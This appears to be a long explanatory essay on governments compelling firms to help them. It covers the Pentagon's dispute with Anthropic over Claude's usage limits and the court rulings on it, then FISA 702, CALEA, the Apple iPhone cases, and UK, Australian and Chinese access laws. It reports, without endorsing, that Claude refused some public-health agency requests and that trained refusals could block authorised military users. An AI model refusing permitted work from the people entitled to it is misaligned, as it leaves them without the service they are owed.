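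Whether the Act reaches that far depends on which safeguard the government wants removed. The two disputed limits existed only as written terms. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically in Claude Gov, the version built for national security users, and could not see how the Department used it. An order to supply Claude without them might therefore have required new terms but no engineering. The government could argue that a power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks appropriate covers such an order. Anthropic could respond that the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a firm reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Those rules also forbid a firm to give the government worse terms than comparable customers get, but the military's terms were already looser than the public's.

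Retraining a model to stop refusing certain requests would be a much bigger demand. The Act gives some support for it, defining services to include work needed to develop critical technology and letting the president choose any firm capable of filling the order. In 2020 Trump invoked the Act to have General Motors, a carmaker, produce ventilators, but the company had already begun that work with a ventilator company, so the case shows little about whether the government can compel an unwilling firm. The Commerce rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could argue that it does not sell a version of Claude without trained refusals. The government's best reply is that Anthropic had made a special version, Claude Gov, for official customers.

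An order to retrain Claude could also face a constitutional objection. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, and a court might treat an order to train it on different ones as compelled speech. Or the court might regard a model that sorts satellite images as a tool rather than a form of expression. Neither argument has a clear precedent. The government has a stronger case for demanding earlier delivery of an existing product than for demanding a new one designed to its wishes. Forced retraining would leave the Department relying on the work of engineers it had just coerced, at a supplier it did not trust.

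### Cutting off a firm's other customers

Hegseth's ban on dealings with military contractors threatened Anthropic with far larger losses than the end of its own contract. For example, a hypothetical developer, Lodestar, earns 8 billion a year, including 100 million from the defence ministry. Another 2 billion comes from companies that also work for the ministry, and a tenth of that pays for use on ministry projects. Lodestar would lose up to 500 million a year rather than drop one of its usage limits.

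| What the ministry does (invented figures) | Lodestar's yearly loss | Does it give in? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels its own contract | 100 million | No |
| Also keeps the model out of contractors' work for the ministry | 300 million | No |
| Also forbids contractors to deal with Lodestar at all | 2.1 billion | Yes |

The contractors would comply with the ban. A contractor that earns 400 million from the ministry and would spend 5 million switching to a rival model will switch, whatever it thinks of the dispute. The ban gives the ministry 2 billion of extra pressure at almost no cost to itself, because Lodestar and its customers bear the cost. The full ban is also a threat by Nozick's test, since Lodestar would have kept those customers if the ministry had demanded nothing.

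By its own estimate, Anthropic stood to lose far more than its agreement with the Department was worth, which was at most about $100 million a year on average. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made this estimate while seeking an injunction, and the government replied with reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave those reports little weight because she had suspended the measures in March. She also had evidence of early damage. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

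In court the government retreated from Hegseth's announcement. Its lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. They also said the designation Lin was then reviewing would not even stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. But a supplier can still lose customers that no government order covers. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the government's later win in Washington, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor may find that simpler than proving which of its projects used Claude.

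### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth based his determination on two statutes that a firm has to challenge in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Congress passed the older statute in 2010 out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The newer one is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
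|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Warning to the firm | The section requires none, but the secretary must notify Congress | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
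| Court | Federal district court in California, Judge Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Decision | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. An agency head can use section 4713 across the government, but Hegseth applied it only to the Department's own contracts, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains.

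### The case for each side

The Department mainly worried about dependence. Once commanders rely on a model for planning and fighting, a supplier's limit could take effect in the middle of an operation. Anthropic trains refusals and principles into Claude, and in 2025 Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. No one can see everything that training has put into a model by reading its weights, so the Department has to trust the developer with each new version, and by March it no longer trusted Anthropic. Officials, unlike vendors, also answer to voters for military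 decisions. The radio station WFMD quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, saying that "our military needs full access to Anthropic's models" if sensitive systems are to include them.

Anthropic replied that the penalty did not fit the complaint. The Department was free to hire someone else, and Amodei had offered to help. Instead, the government gave an American company with a Top Secret clearance a label that Congress designed with hostile powers in mind. The two limits had been in the terms throughout, while officials praised Claude and sought more of it. Amodei had since begun explaining the limits in public, and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. The technical fears were also mistaken. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Department has installed it, and the Department tests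 each version first. The public-health agency had been using the ordinary commercial product, and the company worked to fix the problem. Amodei had confirmed before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation. If the government can punish a supplier for publicly explaining why it will not sell on certain terms, other suppliers will keep quiet about the dangers of their own products.

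### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She left the Department free to stop using Claude and change suppliers by lawful means.

In her final ruling, on 27 August, she sided with Anthropic on nearly every issue. The only written rationale for the designation was Michael's four-page memo, which he had finished after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. Its main claim was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during combat. The government produced no evidence that the company could do this and dropped the argument. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, which left its loss of trust in Anthropic as the only remaining justification.

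Lin found that the government had lost this trust largely because of what Anthropic said in public, which made the measures retaliation for protected speech. Under the First Amendment test, the government had to show that it would have done the same without the speech. It argued that a silent refusal of the contract term would have created the same risk. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the first mention of a supply-chain risk came after newspapers had reported the dispute. The government had also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed, so accepting the Department's terms would not have removed the supposed danger.

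She also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply, and that a reply would have cleared up the memo's technical errors. In her reading, Section 3252 did not cover Anthropic and did not allow Hegseth to ban a company from contractors' unrelated business. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

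Lin thought it inconsistent to threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential, and then call the company a danger three days later. This seems weaker than her other points, because an army can badly want a product and still fear depending on a supplier that restricts its use. The inconsistency does count against the narrower claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. So do news reports, cited by Lin, that later, in April, the Department's National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

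### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The appeals court in Washington had been less receptive from the start. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one.

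Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Neomi Rao joined. He relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it disapproves of. He wrote that these restrictions had stopped government users more than once, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Lin had asked whether Anthropic would sabotage a system, but Katsas asked whether the product might fail, for any reason, to do what its buyer wanted.

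The statute allowed him to ask this only if "manipulate" does not imply bad faith. Katsas read it to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and read "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. On that reading, the risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

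Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone. She concluded, partly from the history of the Act, that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that under the majority's definition a contractor becomes a certain manipulator, not just a possible one, once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Department finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary rather than Congress's own account of the threat.

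The wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But readers normally take a general phrase at the end of a list to cover acts like those before it, and "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage. Henderson's warning about consequences seems stronger, because many software licences restrict use and some vendors can enforce the restrictions remotely. Katsas's reading would let the Department treat any of these vendors as a security risk, provided it could also make the findings about necessity and less intrusive measures.

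Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He thought it was enough that the Department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and given it a fair opportunity to contest it afterwards. He accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument from the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had still given it a contract. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic refused the clause. Henderson did not reach this question because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

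The two courts' readings of the statutes can both be correct, since an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system is a narrower category than "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Their findings on speech are much harder to reconcile. The dates do not show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's contract decision or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. Michael's memo does not show this either, because it contains complaints about both the terms and the publicity. The breadth of the measures is more informative. Anthropic's refusal of the clause is enough to explain why the Department excluded Claude from its own systems, which was all that the D.C. Circuit had to judge. It does not explain why the Arts endowment had to stop using Claude or why contractors had to end unrelated dealings with the company, and those measures were before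 Lin.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it lets them stand.

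In California, the government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Its earlier appeal of her injunction had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, Anthropic's victory in California lets other agencies buy Claude and lets contractors use it outside their work for the Department, but its defeat in Washington is enough by itself to keep Claude out of the Department's contracts.

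## Legal orders that make a firm help

An order under the Defense Production Act to retrain Claude would have demanded far more than governments usually do when they compel a firm to help. Most orders ask a firm only for records it already holds. Some laws go further and require a firm to maintain a lawful-access capability, so that it can supply the messages of any customer the authorities later name. A few orders have told a firm to write software that it did not have and did not want to exist. Governments often require the firm to keep any of these demands secret.

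For Heron, the invented messaging firm, the lightest duty would be to copy its 90 days of traffic records. To keep a lawful-access capability for the messages themselves, it would have to stop using encryption that it cannot undo. An order to write new software might require it to send one suspect a doctored version of its app. Orders that take more work do not necessarily affect more people, since the doctored app would expose the suspect and those who write to him, while a standing order for records could cover thousands.

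### Handing over existing data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed American intelligence agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each person. Congress passed it in 2008 and let it lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under an approval from March. PRISM is the part of the programme that collects messages from internet companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the legal framework. In practice, the process has four steps.

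1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification, with rules for choosing targets, handling the messages and searching them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually sits in secret, checks the rules and can approve them for up to a year. It does not approve individual targets.
2. The two officials send a directive to each company whose help they want. The company must assist and keep the collection secret. The government pays it, and the statute protects it from customers' lawsuits.
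3. An analyst chooses a foreigner believed to be abroad and a selector which that person uses, such as an email address. The analyst records the reasons, but no judge reviews them beforehand.
4. The FBI passes the selector to the company, which delivers the communications sent to and from it. The NSA receives all of them, and the CIA and FBI receive some.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed PRISM in 2013 by leaking slides that referred to collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies. The companies denied giving the agency any such access. A year later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, described delivery selector by selector, which fits the denials better than the slide. (The NSA had also secretly tapped the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, but the companies had no part in that.)

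The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). An older part of the Act requires an individual application for each target, with evidence that the person is an agent of a foreign power. At a hundred applications a day, the government would need more than nine years to cover them all. This is the practical reason for approving a programme instead of individual targets, but it means that nobody outside the executive branch examines a choice of target before collection begins. The company sees the selector but not the analyst's reasons, so it can contest the directive as a whole but hardly ever a particular target.

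The programme also collects messages that Americans send to a target, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. By its own count, the FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice who criticises the programme, told Congress that the FBI does not track all its searches and that the true number may be much higher.

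In April 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that can receive a directive. The older definition covered telephone carriers, email and cloud companies, and other communication providers with access to people's messages. The new one adds any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could. It exempts hotels, homes, libraries and restaurants, among others. The change followed secret rulings in 2022 and 2023 that one company, whose identity remains classified, fell outside the old definition. Read literally, the new definition could cover an office landlord or a contractor who repairs servers, which is why Goitein described a "dizzying range" of organisations. The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the kind of company in those rulings. The promise offers some reassurance, but a later Attorney General could abandon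 it without asking Congress.

When the law lapsed, some legislators feared that companies would stop cooperating and go to court. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. The transition rules are fairly clear that existing directives bind companies until they expire, that the protection from lawsuits continues, and that the court can still hold a company in contempt. The court read a similar clause the same way in 2008, in a case that Yahoo lost. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can run until 17 March 2027.

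The intelligence chiefs have asked Congress to restore the section. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, are pushing to do this before the newly elected members take their seats. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil-society groups oppose including it and want the FBI to get a court order before it searches for Americans' messages. Such a rule would restrict how the government may use the data without changing the companies' duties.

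### Building a network that carries wiretaps

A company can hand over a conversation only if its equipment can isolate it. On old telephone lines, an agent could listen in by attaching a wire. Digital switches and mobile phones had made this much harder by the early 1990s, and the FBI persuaded Congress to make carriers responsible for keeping wiretaps possible. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA (1994), requires a carrier's equipment to isolate one subscriber's calls, identify the numbers involved and deliver both to the authorities at another location. It must be able to do this without alerting the subscriber or exposing anyone else's calls. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband companies and to internet telephone services that connect with ordinary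 telephone numbers.

CALEA requires carriers to be able to carry out wiretaps, but the authorities still need a court order or other legal authority for each one, and an employee of the carrier has to activate it. A phone company may go months without receiving an order, but it still has to buy equipment that could carry one out. American courts approve a few thousand criminal wiretaps a year, while the capability is built into networks that serve hundreds of millions of people. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, later broke into American carriers and reportedly reached wiretap systems of this kind.

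Congress put three limits in CALEA. Officials may not require a particular design or veto a new feature. The Act exempts "information services", a category that includes email and most messaging. And a carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. A carrier can therefore avoid the duty to decrypt by designing a system to which it holds no key. Apple did something similar in 2014, when it released an iPhone operating system whose encryption it could no longer bypass. Apple is not a carrier, and neither CALEA nor any other federal statute required it to keep a means of access.

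### Writing new software

The Justice Department tried to close this gap with the All Writs Act, a 1789 law. It lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". For instance, a court that has issued a search warrant may order a landlord to unlock the door.

The limits on such orders come mostly from *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). FBI agents investigating illegal gambling had permission to install pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialled from a telephone. The company told them where the lines ran but refused to lease them the spare wires they needed to work unnoticed. The agents searched the neighbourhood for four days without finding another way. The Supreme Court upheld an order to help by five votes to four. It considered how closely the company was connected to the matter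 under investigation, how much of a burden helping would be, and whether the government could manage without the company's help.

Two magistrate judges ruled in opposite ways on similar requests about iPhones in February 2016. The better-known case followed the shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, when Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people. The FBI had Farook's work phone and permission to search it from the county, which owned it, but didn't have the passcode. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses, and it imposed longer and longer delays between guesses. Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would remove both protections and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Only Apple could do this, because an iPhone will not run an operating system without Apple's digital signature.

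Without the limits on guessing, the phone would need about 0.08 seconds to check each passcode. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, so the FBI could try them all in about 13 minutes. Six digits would take up to 22 hours, and six characters drawn from lower-case letters and digits would take up to five and a half years. Removing the limits would therefore be enough to open a phone with a short numerical passcode, without Apple changing the encryption itself.

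| | New York Telephone | San Bernardino | Brooklyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the government wanted | Spare telephone wires | New software for one phone | Data extraction by a method Apple already had |
| The company's connection | Suspects were using its lines | It made the phone and controlled what software would run on it | The same |
| Burden | Small and paid; the company used pen registers itself | Six to ten staff for two to four weeks, by Apple's estimate | Small; Apple had helped in about 70 earlier cases |
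| Could the government manage alone? | No | The FBI said no, then found another way | Prosecutors said no, then obtained the passcode |
| Outcome | The Supreme Court upheld the order | Pym issued the order; the government later dropped it | The magistrate refused; the government dropped its appeal |

Apple argued that it was too far removed from the crime, since it had sold the phone and had no more to do with what followed than a carmaker has with a getaway driver. The government replied that a carmaker does not decide, years after the sale, which software the car will accept. That is a good reply on technical control, but it does not show that Apple had any part in the crime. The telephone company's lines, by contrast, were carrying the suspected gambling calls when the FBI asked for help.

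The immediate burden seems small, a few engineers for a month, but Apple was far more worried about later orders. The Manhattan district attorney had said that his office alone held 175 iPhones it could not open. If Apple had to write the software once, prosecutors across the country would ask for it again, and Apple would have to guard a tool that criminals and foreign governments would badly want. The government answered that the software would work only on Farook's phone and that Apple could keep it on its own premises. Apple could probably have limited the code in that way, but the precedent would still have applied to other phones, and it seems right to count this as part of the burden. In 1977 the Supreme Court had relied on the telephone company's regular use of pen registers for its own purposes, whereas Apple had no such use for software that defeated its own security.

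The weakest part of the government's case was its claim that it needed Apple's help to open Farook's phone. Apple had already supplied the iCloud backups it held, the latest from October 2015. It said the phone might have made a newer backup if the county had not reset Farook's iCloud password at the FBI's request. On 21 March, a day before the hearing, the Justice Department asked for a postponement because an outsider had offered a way to open the phone. A week later, having opened it, the department withdrew the case. The FBI paid roughly a million dollars for the method and never announced any important discovery from the data. In 2018 the department's inspector general reported that FBI officials had not consulted all of the bureau's own specialists before going to court. A contractor used by one FBI unit had already been most of the way to a solution.

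Pym issued her order before Apple could argue against it, so she never ruled on any of these points. Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn gave a fuller opinion after hearing both sides in a case over the phone of Jun Feng, a drug dealer who had already pleaded guilty. The phone ran older software, and Apple could extract the data without writing anything new. Orenstein still refused on 29 February to order Apple to help. He thought the three factors favoured Apple, and that the Act did not authorise such an order anyway, because Congress had debated extending duties like CALEA's to companies such as Apple and had not done so. The government argued that courts could fill the gap when Congress was silent. Orenstein replied that this would let a court grant almost any power that legislators had merely declined to enact. His point is persuasive, though Congress often fails to act for reasons that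 have little to do with the merits. Prosecutors appealed, then dropped the case in April after someone gave them the passcode.

No higher court has settled whether a judge can order a company to write software of this kind. The two cases also show a problem with the necessity test, which requires a judge to ask whether the government could manage without the company's help. The government knows far more about its own methods than the company or the judge does, but in both cases it was wrong about needing that help.

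### Secret notices to Apple in Britain

Parliament has given British ministers an explicit power to make firms help, while American prosecutors had to argue that a law from 1789 gave them one. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary serve a technical capability notice, which requires a firm to maintain the ability to hand over data. The notice can require the firm to remove encryption that it applied itself. The Home Secretary must consult the firm and find the notice necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge called a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. The authorities then need a separate warrant to obtain anyone's data. The firm can ask for a review, but since 2024 it may not make changes during the review that would reduce the access it can give. It may not reveal the notice without permission.

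Apple's dispute with the Home Office concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, its online storage service. Apple normally holds the encryption keys for customers' backups and photos, so it can decrypt this data when it receives a warrant. Customers who turn the setting on keep the keys on their own devices, so Apple cannot read most of what it stores for them.

On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Office had served a notice on Apple in January. The notice reportedly covered Apple's customers worldwide. *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, in Computer Weekly, describes tribunal documents that refer to removing electronic protection where "reasonably practicable" and to several kinds of iCloud data. Two weeks after the *Post*'s report, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. Apple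 gave no reason, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the law would have prohibited the company from naming a notice as the cause.

Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office did not want the tribunal's website to reveal that there was a hearing. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, called this "a truly extraordinary step" and refused to take it. On 7 April they rejected a request to conceal the parties and the subject of the claim. By then, two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, had brought their own complaint with two individuals.

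The American government also objected, because a worldwide notice would reach Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the notice. The *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September. Privacy International's timeline, *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, describes the second notice as aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim in October, citing changed circumstances, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

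For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. On 19 November, the judges in the second claim stated that Apple has received one (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The Home Secretary had argued that confirmation would damage national security. But the tribunal inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief newspapers, and the government had also let Apple brief members of the US administration. The tribunal found that anyone with even a passing interest already knew about the notice, according to the summary in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026).

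The judges were sceptical even though the tribunal usually defers to ministers on such questions. In 2025 it had said that it must accept the Home Secretary's view of the danger unless that view was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), her evidence was that officials had looked into the newspaper reports and identified no government source, but she gave no details of the inquiry. She also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had caused harm.

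The contents of the notice and part of the litigation remain secret. The hearing in September 2026 had a public part, a private part without the campaign groups and a closed part without Apple. In the closed part, a lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued points that supported the absent parties. Apple may therefore have to contest the notice without seeing all the evidence for it. Two American legislators told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple discuss the matter with the Attorney General and the Vice President, but had explicitly forbidden it to go into detail with Congress.

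One argument for secrecy is that suspects may switch services if the authorities confirm which ones they can read. But in 2018 officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, expected the details of any such scheme to become public and did not think that criminals would simply switch, as Martin (2026) recalls in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. Martin also quotes the government's defence that a judge can authorise entry to a suspect's home and that "the online world is no different". The comparison works for a warrant, which concerns one suspect, but a notice that stops a company from offering strong encryption affects everyone who might have used it. Andrew Dwyer, a security researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, argues that such a notice should not have the secrecy of a live operation.

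New users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection on 21 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but nearly two years after announcing this, Apple had reportedly set no deadline. The feature remains available elsewhere. By Weber's test, the government has some control over the product, because Apple wants to offer the feature in Britain but does not. The government seems to have got much less than it first asked for, and it probably retreated more because of American objections than because of anything in British law. The tribunal has yet to decide whether the notice is lawful. Apple argues that the Act does not let ministers regulate the privacy services a company offers, and that the notice interferes disproportionately with human rights. The parties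 are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027.

### Australia's graded scheme

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets the government request or order a company's help. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice compels a company to give help it is already able to give. A technical capability notice can require it to build a new capability, and needs the approval of both the Attorney-General and the communications minister. A company that disobeys a notice faces a fine, which was about A$10 million when the law passed. Unauthorised disclosure of information about a request or notice can bring up to five years in prison.

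The Act forbids any notice that would make a company introduce a "systemic weakness" or stop it from repairing one. Parliament defined the term as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, and excluded weaknesses that a company introduces selectively into a device connected with a particular person. A second clause rules out help likely to endanger the security of information belonging to anyone else.

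The definition could support either side in the case of Farook's phone. The government would argue that the software was for a single device. Apple would reply that changing a few lines of code would make it work on every iPhone of that model, and that a thief could make those changes if he also obtained Apple's signature. The outcome would depend on how likely a leak must be to meet the definition. A company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, which seems better than leaving the question to the minister who wants the software.

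Police reports for the first years show a few dozen voluntary requests and no capability notices. A company that receives a request knows that an order could follow, so the compulsory powers may influence firms that never receive a notice. The government might cite the figures as evidence of restraint, but they don't show how many firms helped willingly rather than to avoid an order.

### China's general duty and its rule on software flaws

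Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in 2017, provides in translation that "all organisations and citizens shall support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work" in accordance with the law. They must also "protect national intelligence work secrets they are aware of". The state promises to protect those who help.

Western governments cited Article 7 when they restricted equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Huawei commissioned an opinion from Zhong Lun, a large Chinese law firm, which concluded in 2018 that no Chinese law lets the authorities make a manufacturer plant backdoors. On this reading, "in accordance with the law" means that firms must give only the help that another rule authorises, and Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. The text gives this argument some support,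 since Article 7 specifies no kind of assistance and carries no penalty of its own, although another article allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work.

Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, answered in 2019 that the opinion treated legal limits as if a company could enforce them against the security services. An American company can challenge a Section 702 directive in court, and Apple has taken the Home Secretary to a tribunal. A Chinese company can complain about abuses to an agency's superiors, but it has no comparable independent court to hear a challenge. Clarke's argument makes the wording of Article 7 less important to both sides. If the state can get its way whatever the law says, a narrower article would protect nobody. Critics who quote the article as proof that every Chinese firm spies also rely on it too heavily, because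 it shows that a firm would find it hard to refuse a request, not that the state has made one.

Other Chinese laws impose more specific duties. The Counterterrorism Law of 2015 requires telecoms and internet companies to provide technical interfaces and decryption for terrorism investigations. Under a regulation in force since September 2021, a company that makes software or network equipment must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not it has a fix. The regulation also forbids passing details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

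If a company needs 60 days to repair a flaw, the ministry will know about it for at least 58 days while customers remain exposed. Officials can use that time to warn the operators of power stations and banks, which is a legitimate reason for the rule. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires reports within 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, while the Chinese rule also covers flaws that no attacker has found. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, whose hackers could use them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but neither account links a particular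 attack to a particular report.

The ministry's treatment of Alibaba Cloud suggests how it enforces the rule. In November 2021 an engineer there found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that huge numbers of websites relied on, and privately told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it, as security researchers normally do. The ministry learned of the flaw from others about two weeks later and suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. The two-day deadline did not clearly apply, because Log4j was Apache's product, but Alibaba Cloud publicly accepted the blame and promised to improve its reporting.

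## Whether access built for one government can be kept from others

CALEA and Britain's technical capability notices rest on the assumption that a company can build a way in for the authorities and keep everyone else out. Many computer-security researchers doubt this. Fifteen of them, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, gave the best-known statement of the case against it. Most of them had also worked on a 1997 report about similar plans, which grew out of the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a master key for the US government. Their argument comes down to four premises:

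1. A duty to provide access adds a capability that the product would not otherwise have.
2. The capability works for anyone who gets hold of it, because it cannot distinguish an officer with a warrant from an intruder.
3. Skilled intruders will find it.
4. The expected harm outweighs the benefit to the police.

Heron, the invented messaging firm, can illustrate the first two. Its app encrypts each message with a fresh key that only the recipient's phone can recover. The simplest way to give the police access is key escrow, in which the sender's phone makes a second encrypted copy of the message key that the holder of an escrow key can open. Anyone who holds that one escrow key can unlock every user's messages.

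Escrow also defeats a precaution called forward secrecy, in which phones delete each key after using it. Suppose an intruder has access to Heron's systems for ten days. With forward secrecy, he can read at most those ten days of messages, but if he steals the escrow key, he can read every message he has ever recorded.

Abelson and colleagues give several reasons to think intruders would succeed. Engineers normally keep such a valuable key offline or split it among several people, but both are impractical when the police want quick answers. Secret features are also harder to test. When the NSA examined telephone switches with built-in wiretap functions, it found security problems in every one submitted to it.

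The fourth premise has the least support. The paper does not estimate the harm or the benefit, and puts the burden of doing so on those who want access. It does give a reason to distrust their forecasts. In 1992 an FBI unit wrongly warned that within three years no more than 40 percent of wiretaps would be intelligible.

### A hundred phones in Athens

From August 2004 until early March 2005, intruders tapped the mobile phones of about 100 Vodafone Greece customers, including the prime minister, his wife and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the method in *The Athens Affair* (2007), partly from testimony to the Greek parliament.

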